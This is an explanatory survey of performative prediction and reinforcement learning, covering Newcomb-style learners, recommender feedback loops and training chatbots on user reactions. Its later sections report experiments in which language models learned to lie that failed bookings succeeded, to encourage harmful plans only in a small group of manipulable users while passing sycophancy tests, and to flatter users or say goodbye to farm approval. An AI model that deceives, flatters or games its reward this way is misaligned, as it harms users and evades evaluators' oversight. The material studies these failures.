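Sometimes no single stable policy exists. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that is 0 if the prediction is at least 0.5 and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0. If the designer instead chooses between predicting 0.5 and 0.49 with equal probability, the outcome is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and the average squared error is 0.255. No fixed prediction has an average squared error below 0.25 against the same outcomes. The mixture is therefore almost stable, and choosing two predictions closer to 0.5 brings it closer to stability.

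*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) reports a general result by Farina and Perdomo that, in performative prediction, such mixtures can become stable on average without any limit on sensitivity. Mandal then asks whether the same holds in reinforcement learning, where transitions can also change. The answer depends on the kind of stability the designer wants.

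A mixture of policies is globally stable if no single alternative policy would earn more, on average, in the environments those policies produce. Local stability uses the same comparison but weights each state by how often the deployed policies visit it, not by how often the alternative would. It therefore covers only the immediate effect of small changes.

Mandal's algorithm reaches local stability in any environment, even one that changes abruptly. In each round it multiplies the probability of every action by

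exp(η·w(s)·Q(s,a))

and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here η is the learning rate, w(s) is how often the current policy visits state s, and Q(s,a) is the expected future reward after action a. The final mixture gives equal weight to every policy deployed along the way. The guarantee can take many rounds. With ten states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, about 69,000 deployments guarantee that the gap is no larger than 1, on a scale where the highest possible value is 10.

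Global stability can be impossible, even for mixtures. Mandal proves this with an example in which the agent goes through a chain of stages and chooses between two actions at each one. One action is safe, the other sometimes ends the attempt, and the only reward comes after the last stage. The environment responds to each policy by setting the safe action to whichever one leaves that policy worse off.

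In an example with ten stages, the unsafe action has a 20% risk of failure at each stage. A mixture of two almost random policies, each leaning slightly towards a different action, survives each stage about 90% of the time and all ten about 35% of the time. Each action is safe in half of the environments, so a small change to the policy gains nothing on average, and the mixture is almost perfectly locally stable. However, comparing policies one stage at a time understates the benefit of being right at every stage. A policy that always takes the first action survives all ten stages every time in half of the environments and 11% of the time in the others, for an average of 55%.

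When the policy affects only the rewards and not the transitions, this obstacle disappears, and a version of the algorithm without the weights w(s) reaches global stability however abruptly the rewards change. If the transition probabilities vary within a range ε_p around some fixed values, the guarantee allows a gap of up to γ·ε_p/(1 − γ)³. With γ = 0.9 and ε_p = 0.01, the gap can be as large as 9 out of a possible 10, so the result guarantees almost nothing.

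Mandal also proves a lower bound of γ·ε_p/(8(1 − γ)), or about 0.011 in the same example, and describes a gap of this kind as unavoidable. The proof covers only learners with a limited number of attempts, about 8,300 for 20 actions and a range of 0.01. For unlimited attempts, the chain example still shows that the gap cannot be zero, but the minimum it establishes is smaller.

A policy can be both locally and globally stable and still earn much less than another policy would. Both kinds of stability compare alternatives in the environments that the deployed policies have already produced, without letting the environment react to the alternative. In the example where always choosing b earns 0.1 and always choosing a would earn 1, always choosing b is both locally and globally stable.

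## Rewards that depend on the agent's action probabilities

The retraining methods in the previous section update the policy once per deployment. Many reinforcement learners instead update it after every action, and the environment may respond to each small change. Bell and colleagues study such learners in what they call Newcomblike decision processes. These differ from ordinary reinforcement learning problems in that the reward and the next state may depend on the agent's whole policy as well as on its action. The environment can respond to the policy in any way, rational or not, so in the self-driving car example the other drivers may misjudge the risk of a rare crash.

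The learners are value-based, which means that they estimate how much each action will earn and prefer the actions with the highest estimates. Most of the problems below have a single state, and only the immediate reward counts. After taking action a and receiving reward r, the agent updates its estimate Q(a) to

(1 − α)·Q(a) + α·r

where α is the learning rate. An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and otherwise tries another action at random. A softmax agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ), where τ is the temperature. As ε or τ falls towards zero, both come to favour the action with the highest estimate.

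### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box, and can take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to one-box, and nothing if the predictor expected it to two-box.

In the version by Bell and colleagues, the predictor knows the agent's probabilities but not its eventual choice. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the opaque box holds 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty. The transparent box always holds 5. One-boxing therefore pays 10p on average and two-boxing pays 5 + 10p, so the policy earns

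p·10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

| Probability of one-boxing | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | Policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Two-boxing gives 5 more reward than one-boxing whatever the probability p of one-boxing, so a learner that compares the two actions keeps lowering p, and the opaque box is empty more and more often. The learner ends at p = 0 with a reward of 5, although it would get 10 at p = 1.

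Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods for future work, but the two-term gradient from the first section gives the same outcome for these methods. Raising p shifts probability from two-boxing to one-boxing, which lowers the average reward by 5 per unit of p. It also fills the opaque box more often, which raises the average reward by 10 per unit of p. The ordinary update includes only the first effect, so it also lowers p.

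### Ratifiable policies

In philosophical decision theory, a decision is ratifiable if the acts it leads to are still the best ones given that the agent has made that decision. Bell and colleagues apply this idea to policies. Let q_π(a|s) be the true expected future reward of action a in state s when the agent follows π and the environment responds to π. The policy is strongly ratifiable if, in every state,

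π(a|s) > 0 only for actions with the highest q_π(a|s)

In Newcomb's problem, always two-boxing is the only strongly ratifiable policy, but other problems have several. Suppose an agent plays a coordination game against an opponent who draws actions from the same policy. The agent's reward is 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 otherwise. If the agent chooses a with probability p, the expected reward is 2p for a and 1 − p for b. Always choosing a is ratifiable and earns 2, and always choosing b is ratifiable and earns 1. The mixture with p = 1/3 is also ratifiable, because both actions have an expected reward of 2/3. However, it is unstable, because a has the higher expected reward when p is above 1/3 and b does when p is below 1/3.

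Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can converge only to a strongly ratifiable policy if it becomes greedy in the long run and its estimates become accurate. Suppose that the policy settles on π, and that π still takes an action that pays less than another. The estimates would eventually reflect the difference, and the agent would stop taking the worse action, so the policy would not have settled after all. For agents that keep a separate estimate for each state and action, the estimates do become accurate if the environment responds continuously, the agent tries every action infinitely often and the learning rates are suitable. (Estimates from neural networks can go wrong in other ways, which a later section covers.)

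An agent that stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes give the same reward. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including one-boxing. An agent that stops two-boxing early, perhaps after a few unlucky rewards, can therefore keep one-boxing and get a reward of 10.

Sometimes the best policy does not meet even the weak condition. In another of their examples, the reward for action b is −100(p − ½)², where p is the probability of taking a, and the reward for a is always 1 higher. The best policy has p = 0.505 and an expected reward of about 0.50. But a learner that keeps exploring can converge only to always taking a, which gives a reward of −24.

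### Why a ratifiable policy exists

If rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, at least one strongly ratifiable policy exists. The proof is short when there is one state and two actions, a and b. Let g(p) be the reward of a minus the reward of b when the agent takes a with probability p. If g(1) is zero or positive, always taking a is ratifiable, and if g(0) is zero or negative, always taking b is. Otherwise g is positive at p = 0 and negative at p = 1, so by continuity it is zero somewhere in between, and that mixture is ratifiable. Bell and colleagues prove the general case with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends this kind of argument to many dimensions.

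If rewards change abruptly with the agent's action probabilities, there may be no ratifiable policy. Suppose action b always gives a reward of ½, while action a gives 1 if its probability is at most ½ and 0 otherwise. A mixture would be ratifiable only if both actions gave the same reward, which never happens. Neither pure policy is ratifiable, because the other action would give a higher reward. Bell and colleagues expect most real responses to an agent's policy to be continuous, because others usually have to estimate the agent's probabilities from samples of its behaviour.

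### Death in Damascus

In the Death in Damascus problem, Death has predicted where a traveller will be tomorrow and will wait there. The traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and receives a reward of 10 for avoiding Death. If the traveller stays with probability p, the expected reward is 10(1 − p) for staying and 10p for fleeing. The even mix is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one, with an expected reward of 5.

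An ε-greedy agent with rare exploration cannot choose each city with equal probability, because it always gives one city a probability of 1 − ε. If it never stops exploring, it therefore cannot converge to any policy. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the agent mostly stays in Damascus. The average reward is 0.1 for staying and 9.9 for fleeing to Aleppo, so the agent's occasional trips there eventually lead it to switch, and Death switches too. Even if the agent spends half its time in each city in the long run, its average reward is only about 0.2 per round, because Death can nearly always predict its next choice.

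Bell and colleagues also study agents that become nearly deterministic in one-state problems. They prove that if such an agent's action frequencies converge, every action with a positive long-run frequency must earn the same reward when the agent always takes it. Death in Damascus meets this condition, since always staying and always fleeing both earn 0. In Newcomb's problem the two rewards are 10 and 5, so the frequencies cannot settle on a mixture.

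### Cooling slowly enough

A softmax agent can play a mixture of actions, because it gives similar probabilities to actions with similar estimated values. Bell and colleagues tested whether it finds the right mixture in a version of Death in Damascus where meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability q, the expected reward is 10 − 5q in Aleppo and 10q in Damascus. These are equal at q = 2/3, which is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one, with an expected reward of 6.67. The uneven mixture makes convergence easier to recognise, because a softmax agent at a high temperature mixes almost evenly whatever it has learned.

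After n steps, the temperature was n^(−k), so a larger k meant faster cooling. The researchers counted a run as converged if the agent's estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 steps. An agent that always went to Aleppo would estimate 5. They did at least 20,000 runs for each value of k and found that the agent converged reliably when cooling was slow enough. The curve of success rates had a kink at k = 0.5, which they do not think is an artefact.

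Sampling noise may explain the kink. The agent chooses Aleppo twice as often as Damascus when its estimate for Aleppo is higher by 0.69 times the temperature. This gap shrinks like n^(−k), while random errors in an average of n rewards shrink like n^(−0.5). If k is above 0.5, the errors eventually become larger than the gap, and the agent may settle on one city because of noise.

### A best policy that repels the learner

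Slow cooling does not always help. In the Repellor Problem, which Bell and colleagues designed for this purpose, the agent takes three actions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Action i pays on average

p_(i+1) + 8788·p_i·(p₁ − ¼)(p₂ − ¼)(p₃ − ¼)

where the second term counts only if all three probabilities are at least ¼, and action 1 follows action 3. The even mix is the only ratifiable policy. It is also the best, with a reward of about 2.03.

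Near the even mix, an action's reward rises as the agent takes it more often. For example, at probabilities of 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, the three actions give rewards of 2.03, 1.84 and 1.88, so the agent takes the first action even more often. By the slope rule, a softmax agent's even mix becomes unstable once the temperature falls below about 1.5. When any probability drops below 1/4, only the first term of the reward remains, and no such policy has an expected reward above 1/3. If the agent mostly takes action 1, action 3 gives the highest reward. Once it mostly takes action 3, action 2 does, and once it mostly takes action 2, action 1 does again.

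Bell and colleagues prove that the policy almost surely never converges if the agent explores forever, uses the same learning rate for every action and becomes ever more sensitive to small differences between its estimates. A softmax agent whose temperature falls to zero meets the last condition.

### Cycles that grow longer

In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. The opponent chooses each action with the same probability as the agent does. The even mix is again the only ratifiable policy, but here it is the worst policy, with an average reward of −3. Always playing rock gives a reward of 0 because every round is a draw, but it is not ratifiable because switching to paper would beat the opponent's rock and give a reward of 1.

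Bell and colleagues conjecture that slowly cooling softmax agents never converge to a policy in this game, and that even the action frequencies of ε-greedy agents never converge. They have proved neither claim, but five runs with each kind of agent support both. The ε-greedy agents, with ε = 0.01, kept switching between actions, and each cycle took longer than the last.

Fictitious play, a method in which each player chooses the best response to the other players' average past behaviour, helps explain why the cycles lengthen. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1964 that it can cycle for ever without reaching a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Suppose a population plays loss-averse rock-paper-scissors against itself and has so far played rock 100 times, scissors 10 times and paper once. Rock and paper are then equally good responses to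 this record, since rock scores 10 − 10 × 1 = 0 and paper scores 100 − 10 × 10 = 0. The players switch to paper and keep playing it until its count reaches 1,000, when scissors becomes equally good. They then play scissors until its count reaches 10,000. Each phase lasts ten times as long as the one before, because the new action has to outweigh a longer record.

Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2009) prove in *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria* that the mixed equilibrium of such cyclic games is unstable under a continuous-time version of fictitious play if the equilibrium payoff is lower than the payoff for a draw. Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors meets this condition because its equilibrium payoff is −3. Bell and colleagues studied agents that average the rewards of each action separately and do not track the opponent's play, so the result supports their conjecture but does not prove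 it.

If the players instead give more weight to recent rounds, the cycle keeps a steady speed. Benaïm and colleagues show that the average frequency of each action then converges if the weight on older rounds decays slowly. In this game, symmetry makes each average one third, as at the equilibrium. The players' average reward would be close to 0, whereas the equilibrium reward is −3, so an observer who saw only the average frequencies might wrongly think that the players had reached the equilibrium. Benaïm and colleagues use the convergence of averages to explain market experiments in which average prices matched the equilibrium while prices kept cycling.

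Such cycles can occur under more than one learning rule. In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) compare a continuous version of fictitious play with the replicator dynamic, which gradually shifts probability towards actions with above-average payoffs. They prove that a repeating sequence of play is stable under one rule exactly when it is stable under the other, and give an efficient test for whether a given sequence is stable. Their results cover games between separate learners, so they do not settle the conjecture about an agent whose opponent always copies its policy.

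### Ratifiable and performatively stable policies

In a one-state problem, a policy is strongly ratifiable exactly when it is performatively stable. With more states, strong ratifiability is a slightly stronger condition, because a performatively stable policy may take bad actions in states it never reaches.

In the model of Bell and colleagues, a strongly ratifiable policy is an equilibrium if the environment draws its response afresh at each step, because then only the average response matters. Mandal and colleagues write that this model does not lead to a notion of equilibrium, because the environment's response to a policy is partly random. But both papers use the same fixed-point theorem to prove that an equilibrium exists.

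Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, describe the same connection for a system that forecasts the probability of an event. If a forecast of p makes the true probability f(p), and the scoring rule rewards accuracy, a forecast is performatively stable exactly when f(p) = p. Such a forecast is also a Nash equilibrium of a game in which one player chooses the forecast and the other adjusts the beliefs about the event. A forecaster that maximises its score but ignores its own influence on the event can settle only on a forecast where f(p) = p.

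Treutlein and Hudson consider this a possible advantage. A forecaster that takes its influence into account may score higher with a false forecast, as the optimal model did in the previous section. A stable forecast is at least accurate, although it may still bring about a bad event.

### Learning the value of whole policies

An agent can avoid the failure in Newcomb's problem by estimating the reward of each policy instead of each action. Suppose it follows p = 0, p = 0.5 and p = 1 for many rounds each. The average rewards approach 5, 7.5 and 10, so it chooses p = 1. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such learners converge to the best of the policies they consider. Treutlein and Hudson likewise note that a learner that estimates a score for each possible forecast would find the optimal forecast, not just a stable one.

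The difficulty is that there are so many policies, about 26 billion with ten states, two actions in each state and eleven possible probabilities per state. Bell and colleagues mention neural networks that predict a policy's reward from the policy itself, which could generalise from a few trials to many policies, but they say it is unclear how practical this is. Each trial also takes time, like the trial deployments in the previous section.

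### Environments that simulate the agent

An environment may also reward an agent for what it would do in a situation that has not arisen. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) defines an extended environment as one that receives the agent's program as well as the history of its interaction with the agent. Such an environment can run a copy of the agent on an invented history, so two agents that behave identically in every situation they actually meet can earn different rewards.

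In one of their examples, the Tempting Button, an agent moves through a series of rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. Pushing the button pays 1 and leaving it alone pays −1. In a room without a button, the agent's action has no effect on the reward. The environment instead simulates what the agent would do if there were a button, and pays −1 if it would push and 1 if it would not. An agent that pushes with probability p earns on average

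¼(2p − 1) + ¾(1 − 2p) = ½ − p

Always pushing earns −0.5 per room, and never pushing earns 0.5. But whenever the agent sees a button, pushing gives a reward 2 higher than not pushing, just as two-boxing always gives 5 more than one-boxing.

Alexander and colleagues tested four standard algorithms for 100,000 steps with five random seeds. Q-learning and its neural-network version, DQN, estimate the values of actions, while A2C and PPO are policy-gradient methods.

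| Algorithm | Average reward per room |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.45 |
| DQN | −0.47 |
| A2C | −0.50 |
| PPO | −0.24 |

By the formula, an agent that pushed the button 74% of the time would earn PPO's score. All four algorithms did worse than choosing at random, which would earn 0. The policy-gradient methods don't estimate the value of individual actions, so such estimates can't explain why they choose the button, but they too credit each reward to the actions that came before it. In a room without a button, the reward depends on a choice the agent did not make in that room.

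### Infra-Bayesian agents

Some agents choose among whole policies by reasoning about the environment instead of trying each one. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decisions under uncertainty that no single probability distribution can express. The agent keeps a set of possible models of the environment, calculates each policy's expected reward under every model, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward.

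They tested it on a version of Newcomb's problem where the transparent box holds 1, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing, and the predictor makes mistakes. If the predictor's accuracy is A and the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability p(2A − 1) + 1 − A. The average reward is therefore

10·[p(2A − 1) + 1 − A] + 1 − p

This rises with p when 10(2A − 1) is greater than 1, which means A is above 0.55. With an accuracy of 0.9, for example, always one-boxing earns 9 and always two-boxing earns 2. The agent chose correctly, one-boxing when the accuracy was above 0.55 and two-boxing when it was below. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach also finds the best policies in both versions of Death in Damascus and in the coordination game.

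The agent had nothing to learn in Newcomb's problem, because the researchers gave it the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy. When the environment is fully known, a policy's worst-case expected reward equals its expected reward, so any agent that compared whole policies by expected reward would have chosen the same one. The experiment is good evidence for evaluating policies instead of actions, but not for the worst-case rule.

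Aryal and colleagues tested learning with the worst-case rule in a problem where rewards do not depend on the policy. The agent chose between two arms, and in risky worlds the arm with the higher reward occasionally produced a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, 4% of the infra-Bayesian agent's runs ended in such a loss, compared with 65% for an ordinary Bayesian agent that wrongly believed 99% of worlds to be safe. A Bayesian agent with the correct belief did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution left it with a median shortfall of 39.6 from the best possible reward, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct belief.

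## Recommenders and chatbots trained on user reactions

When an agent's environment consists of people, its policy can change them in lasting ways. A recommender shows a video, a user watches or skips it, and the reaction becomes training data for the next version. In simulations of this loop, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) found that the variety of items each user consumed fell over time with every recommender tested.

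The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a deployed video recommender trained with reinforcement learning, first from a reward model and, after full deployment, from users' reactions to its own recommendations. In live tests, training on the reactions raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for the reward model. The developers expect real reactions to be harder to exploit than a reward model's estimates. They may be right, but watch time can also rise because the users have changed.

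### Learning tastes and changing them

Suppose half of a platform's users are partisans, who click on 40% of angry political posts, and half are moderates, who click on 10%. If everyone sees such posts, the overall click rate is 25%. It could rise to 34% in any of these ways:

- The recommender learns to show moderates recipes, which they click on 28% of the time.
- Many moderates leave, so that partisans make up 80% of the users.
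- Moderates get used to angry posts and start clicking on 28% of them.

The click rate alone cannot distinguish between them. Showing recipes serves tastes that moderates already had. If moderates leave or change, however, the same angry post earns more clicks than before because earlier recommendations altered the audience. (A recommender that could observe each user's type and current tastes might treat both as ordinary changes of situation, but real systems have to infer them from behaviour.)

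Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, introduced a term that covers both kinds of change in the audience. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm's own behaviour causes in the data it receives. The shift can be desirable, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts. The worry is that a system meant to get better at predicting people might instead make them easier to predict.

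### The outer training loop

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if pursuing it would improve the learner's score but the learner behaves as if it did not exist. For example, a recommender trained only on the next click cannot learn that shaping a user's tastes today would earn more clicks next month. The researchers built two small environments, which they call unit tests, to check whether changing the training method would reveal such an incentive.

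In one of them, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always gives ½ more immediate reward than cooperating, but a learner that always defects gets −½ per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The learner's discount factor is 0, so it should consider only the immediate reward and defect. It fails the test if it mostly cooperates. Cooperation here represents behaviour the designer does not want, such as influencing users now to get more clicks later.

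The other test uses supervised learning. The learner predicts two random numbers, both with a mean of zero, so the most accurate prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no random variation in the next round. That prediction adds at least 0.25 to the current squared error and removes the first number's variance from the next round's error.

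Ordinary gradient-based learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, a common way to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still trained only on its immediate reward. But learners that had cooperated earlier scored higher when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed the tests, although the reward was the same as before.

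Failures occurred even when the outer loop compared learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, and therefore tends to score higher. The outer loop in effect compares whole policies, which is how an agent can learn to one-box in Newcomb's problem. Comparing policies led to the better outcome in that problem, but here it introduces a long-term incentive that the designer tried to exclude.

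The failure can also have causes other than an outer loop. Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 also failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. While it mostly cooperates, its occasional defections give a reward of ½, so its estimated value of defecting rises until it switches to defecting. From the second round of defecting on, the reward is −½, and it soon switches back.

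Krueger and colleagues tried to remedy this with context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. The benefit of one learner's cooperation then goes to the next learner in that copy. This brought cooperation close to its ordinary level in most settings, though cooperation remained as high as 20% with ten learners and a comparison after every step.

The remedy did not work well on a simulated news site, where showing an article always raised the user's interest in its topic and users visited more or less often depending on how much they liked the top article. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made interests and the user base shift faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. The outer loop increased the shift only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, and reduced it in weaker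 ones. The simulation assumes that people respond in these ways, so it can show how a training method exploits their responses but not how strong those responses are in reality.

### Chatbots rewarded by simulated users

Chatbot developers can also train on user reactions, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what might go wrong, using other language models as the users. In each round, Llama-3-8B-Instruct talked to these simulated users, who marked conversations as good or bad. Training then made the approved responses more likely and the others less likely, and the updated model started the next round.

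The researchers chose situations where bad behaviour would earn approval. Some users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal. Others asked for a booking that failed because of an error they could not see. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage the harmful plans and to report that failed bookings had succeeded. Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour.

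The researchers then made only some of the users in the therapy-style conversations manipulable. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. A model that encouraged everyone would lose the approval of the other 98%, so a model earns the most reward by treating the two groups differently. This selectivity also makes the behaviour hard to detect. With 2% of users manipulable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good judgement).

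Mixing in safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, and it stopped the model from lying about bookings. But the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

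The only feedback loop in this experiment is in data collection. The simulated users followed the same rules in every round, so the failure is reward hacking that exploits a fixed weakness, much like exploiting a model judge. Real users might also come to expect flattery or grow tired of it.

### Later results with real people

Later experiments have tested parts of this account on people. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) reports that Sabour and colleagues gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose an inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful, so helpfulness ratings would have missed the manipulation. Because the researchers supplied the objective directly, the result does not establish that training on ratings would produce such an objective.

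In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained models on feedback from real users, who can mark a message from Meta's chatbot with a heart, called a love reaction. They trained a reward model on past conversations to predict these reactions and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, testing each on at least a million prompts from live users.

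| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the 28% increase is roughly three extra hearts per 10,000 messages. People often give hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not finished. Its tone also became more cheerful.

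This was a single round of training on a biased signal. The hearts came from conversations with earlier models, and the reward model did not change while the new model trained on it. Collecting new hearts and retraining would make the reward depend on the model's own behaviour, but this would not necessarily make the model worse. If users don't give hearts to unwanted goodbyes, the new data would correct that error. But if people who dislike the cheerful tone leave, the remaining users would reward that tone more.

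A single round of preference training can also increase sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this happens when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's high-reward answers. If 30% of the model's answers agree with a user's mistake but 50% of its highest-rated answers do, training that favours highly rated answers will make agreement more common, even if users don't change.

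The training stage at which sycophancy first arises is less clear. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one earlier study found it in models before any preference training, but that the result did not hold for OpenAI's base models. Sycophancy persists in newer systems. A 2026 Anthropic analysis, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations about personal guidance and 38% of those about spirituality.

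### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a deployed chatbot becoming sycophantic began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

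OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gave more detail. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

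An example with invented numbers shows how a useful extra reward can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main reward has a weight of 90% and approval 10%, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.63. If the main reward has a weight of 60% and approval 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering answer scores higher whenever approval has a weight of more than one third.

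OpenAI's automated tests before the launch looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. User approval was both part of the training reward and a reason for the launch, so the trial was poorly suited to catching an error in that reward.

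Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if user trials went well. It also planned to give more weight to expert testing, let volunteers try some models early, and base training more on long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI describes the episode as one round of training on a biased signal, followed by a launch decision that relied on a similar signal. The ratings came from ChatGPT's own users, so a feedback loop could have formed. But OpenAI withdrew the model within days, and neither account reports that users' preferences changed or that OpenAI trained a later model on reactions to the sycophantic one. A slower loop could form if a company repeatedly keeps whichever version people use most. Like the outer loop in population-based training, this selection could favour models that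 change their users, even if each model trains only on immediate reactions.

### How much recommenders change people

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) gives the clearest real example of a closed loop. A short-video platform wanted people to go to bed earlier, so between 1 and 5 a.m. it promoted clips of celebrities telling viewers to sleep. In a randomized experiment, this raised late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

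Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had been showing some people so little celebrity content that it had no data from which to learn that they liked it. The campaign supplied the data, and the recommender adjusted. On this reading, the loop revealed tastes that people already had. The clips might instead have sparked a new interest in celebrities, which would raise use in much the same way.

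Changes in what people choose are generally poor evidence that their tastes have changed. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022), a field experiment with films, found that recommendations influence choices largely by giving people information. Someone who learns that a film exists may watch it without any change in taste. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a study of about 900,000 Spotify users, which found that personalised podcast recommendations made people listen to more podcasts but a narrower range of them. The narrower range could reflect what the system offered rather than a change in taste.

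Experiments on political content come closer to measuring a change in the person, because researchers ask participants about their attitudes directly. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with 8,883 people on a copy of YouTube. In three of them, either two or three of the four recommendations after each video shared its political slant. The slanted recommendations clearly changed what people watched. Attitudes to gun control and the minimum wage hardly moved, and the few significant effects were at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. But people watched for only 23 minutes on average, so the experiments don't show what months of use would do.

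Longer experiments have also found no effect. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and detected no change in political attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes another experiment, which substantially reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics. It did not find that such sources polarize people.

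In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason why switching an algorithm off may reveal little. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. The table shows the effect of switching feeds, in percentage points, compared with keeping the same feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
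|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the feed algorithm on had statistically significant effects, but switching it off did not. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and some people began following the accounts that posted them. Posts from those accounts still appear in a chronological feed, so turning the algorithm off does not undo its earlier influence. People who had already chosen the chronological feed may also differ from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure. Neither change affected which party people supported or how they felt about the two parties.

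More targeted changes to a feed can affect those feelings. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X that moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in their feeds. Users felt warmer towards the other party when they saw fewer of these posts and colder when they saw more. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that posts chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm made readers feel worse about the opposing side by 0.17 standard deviations.

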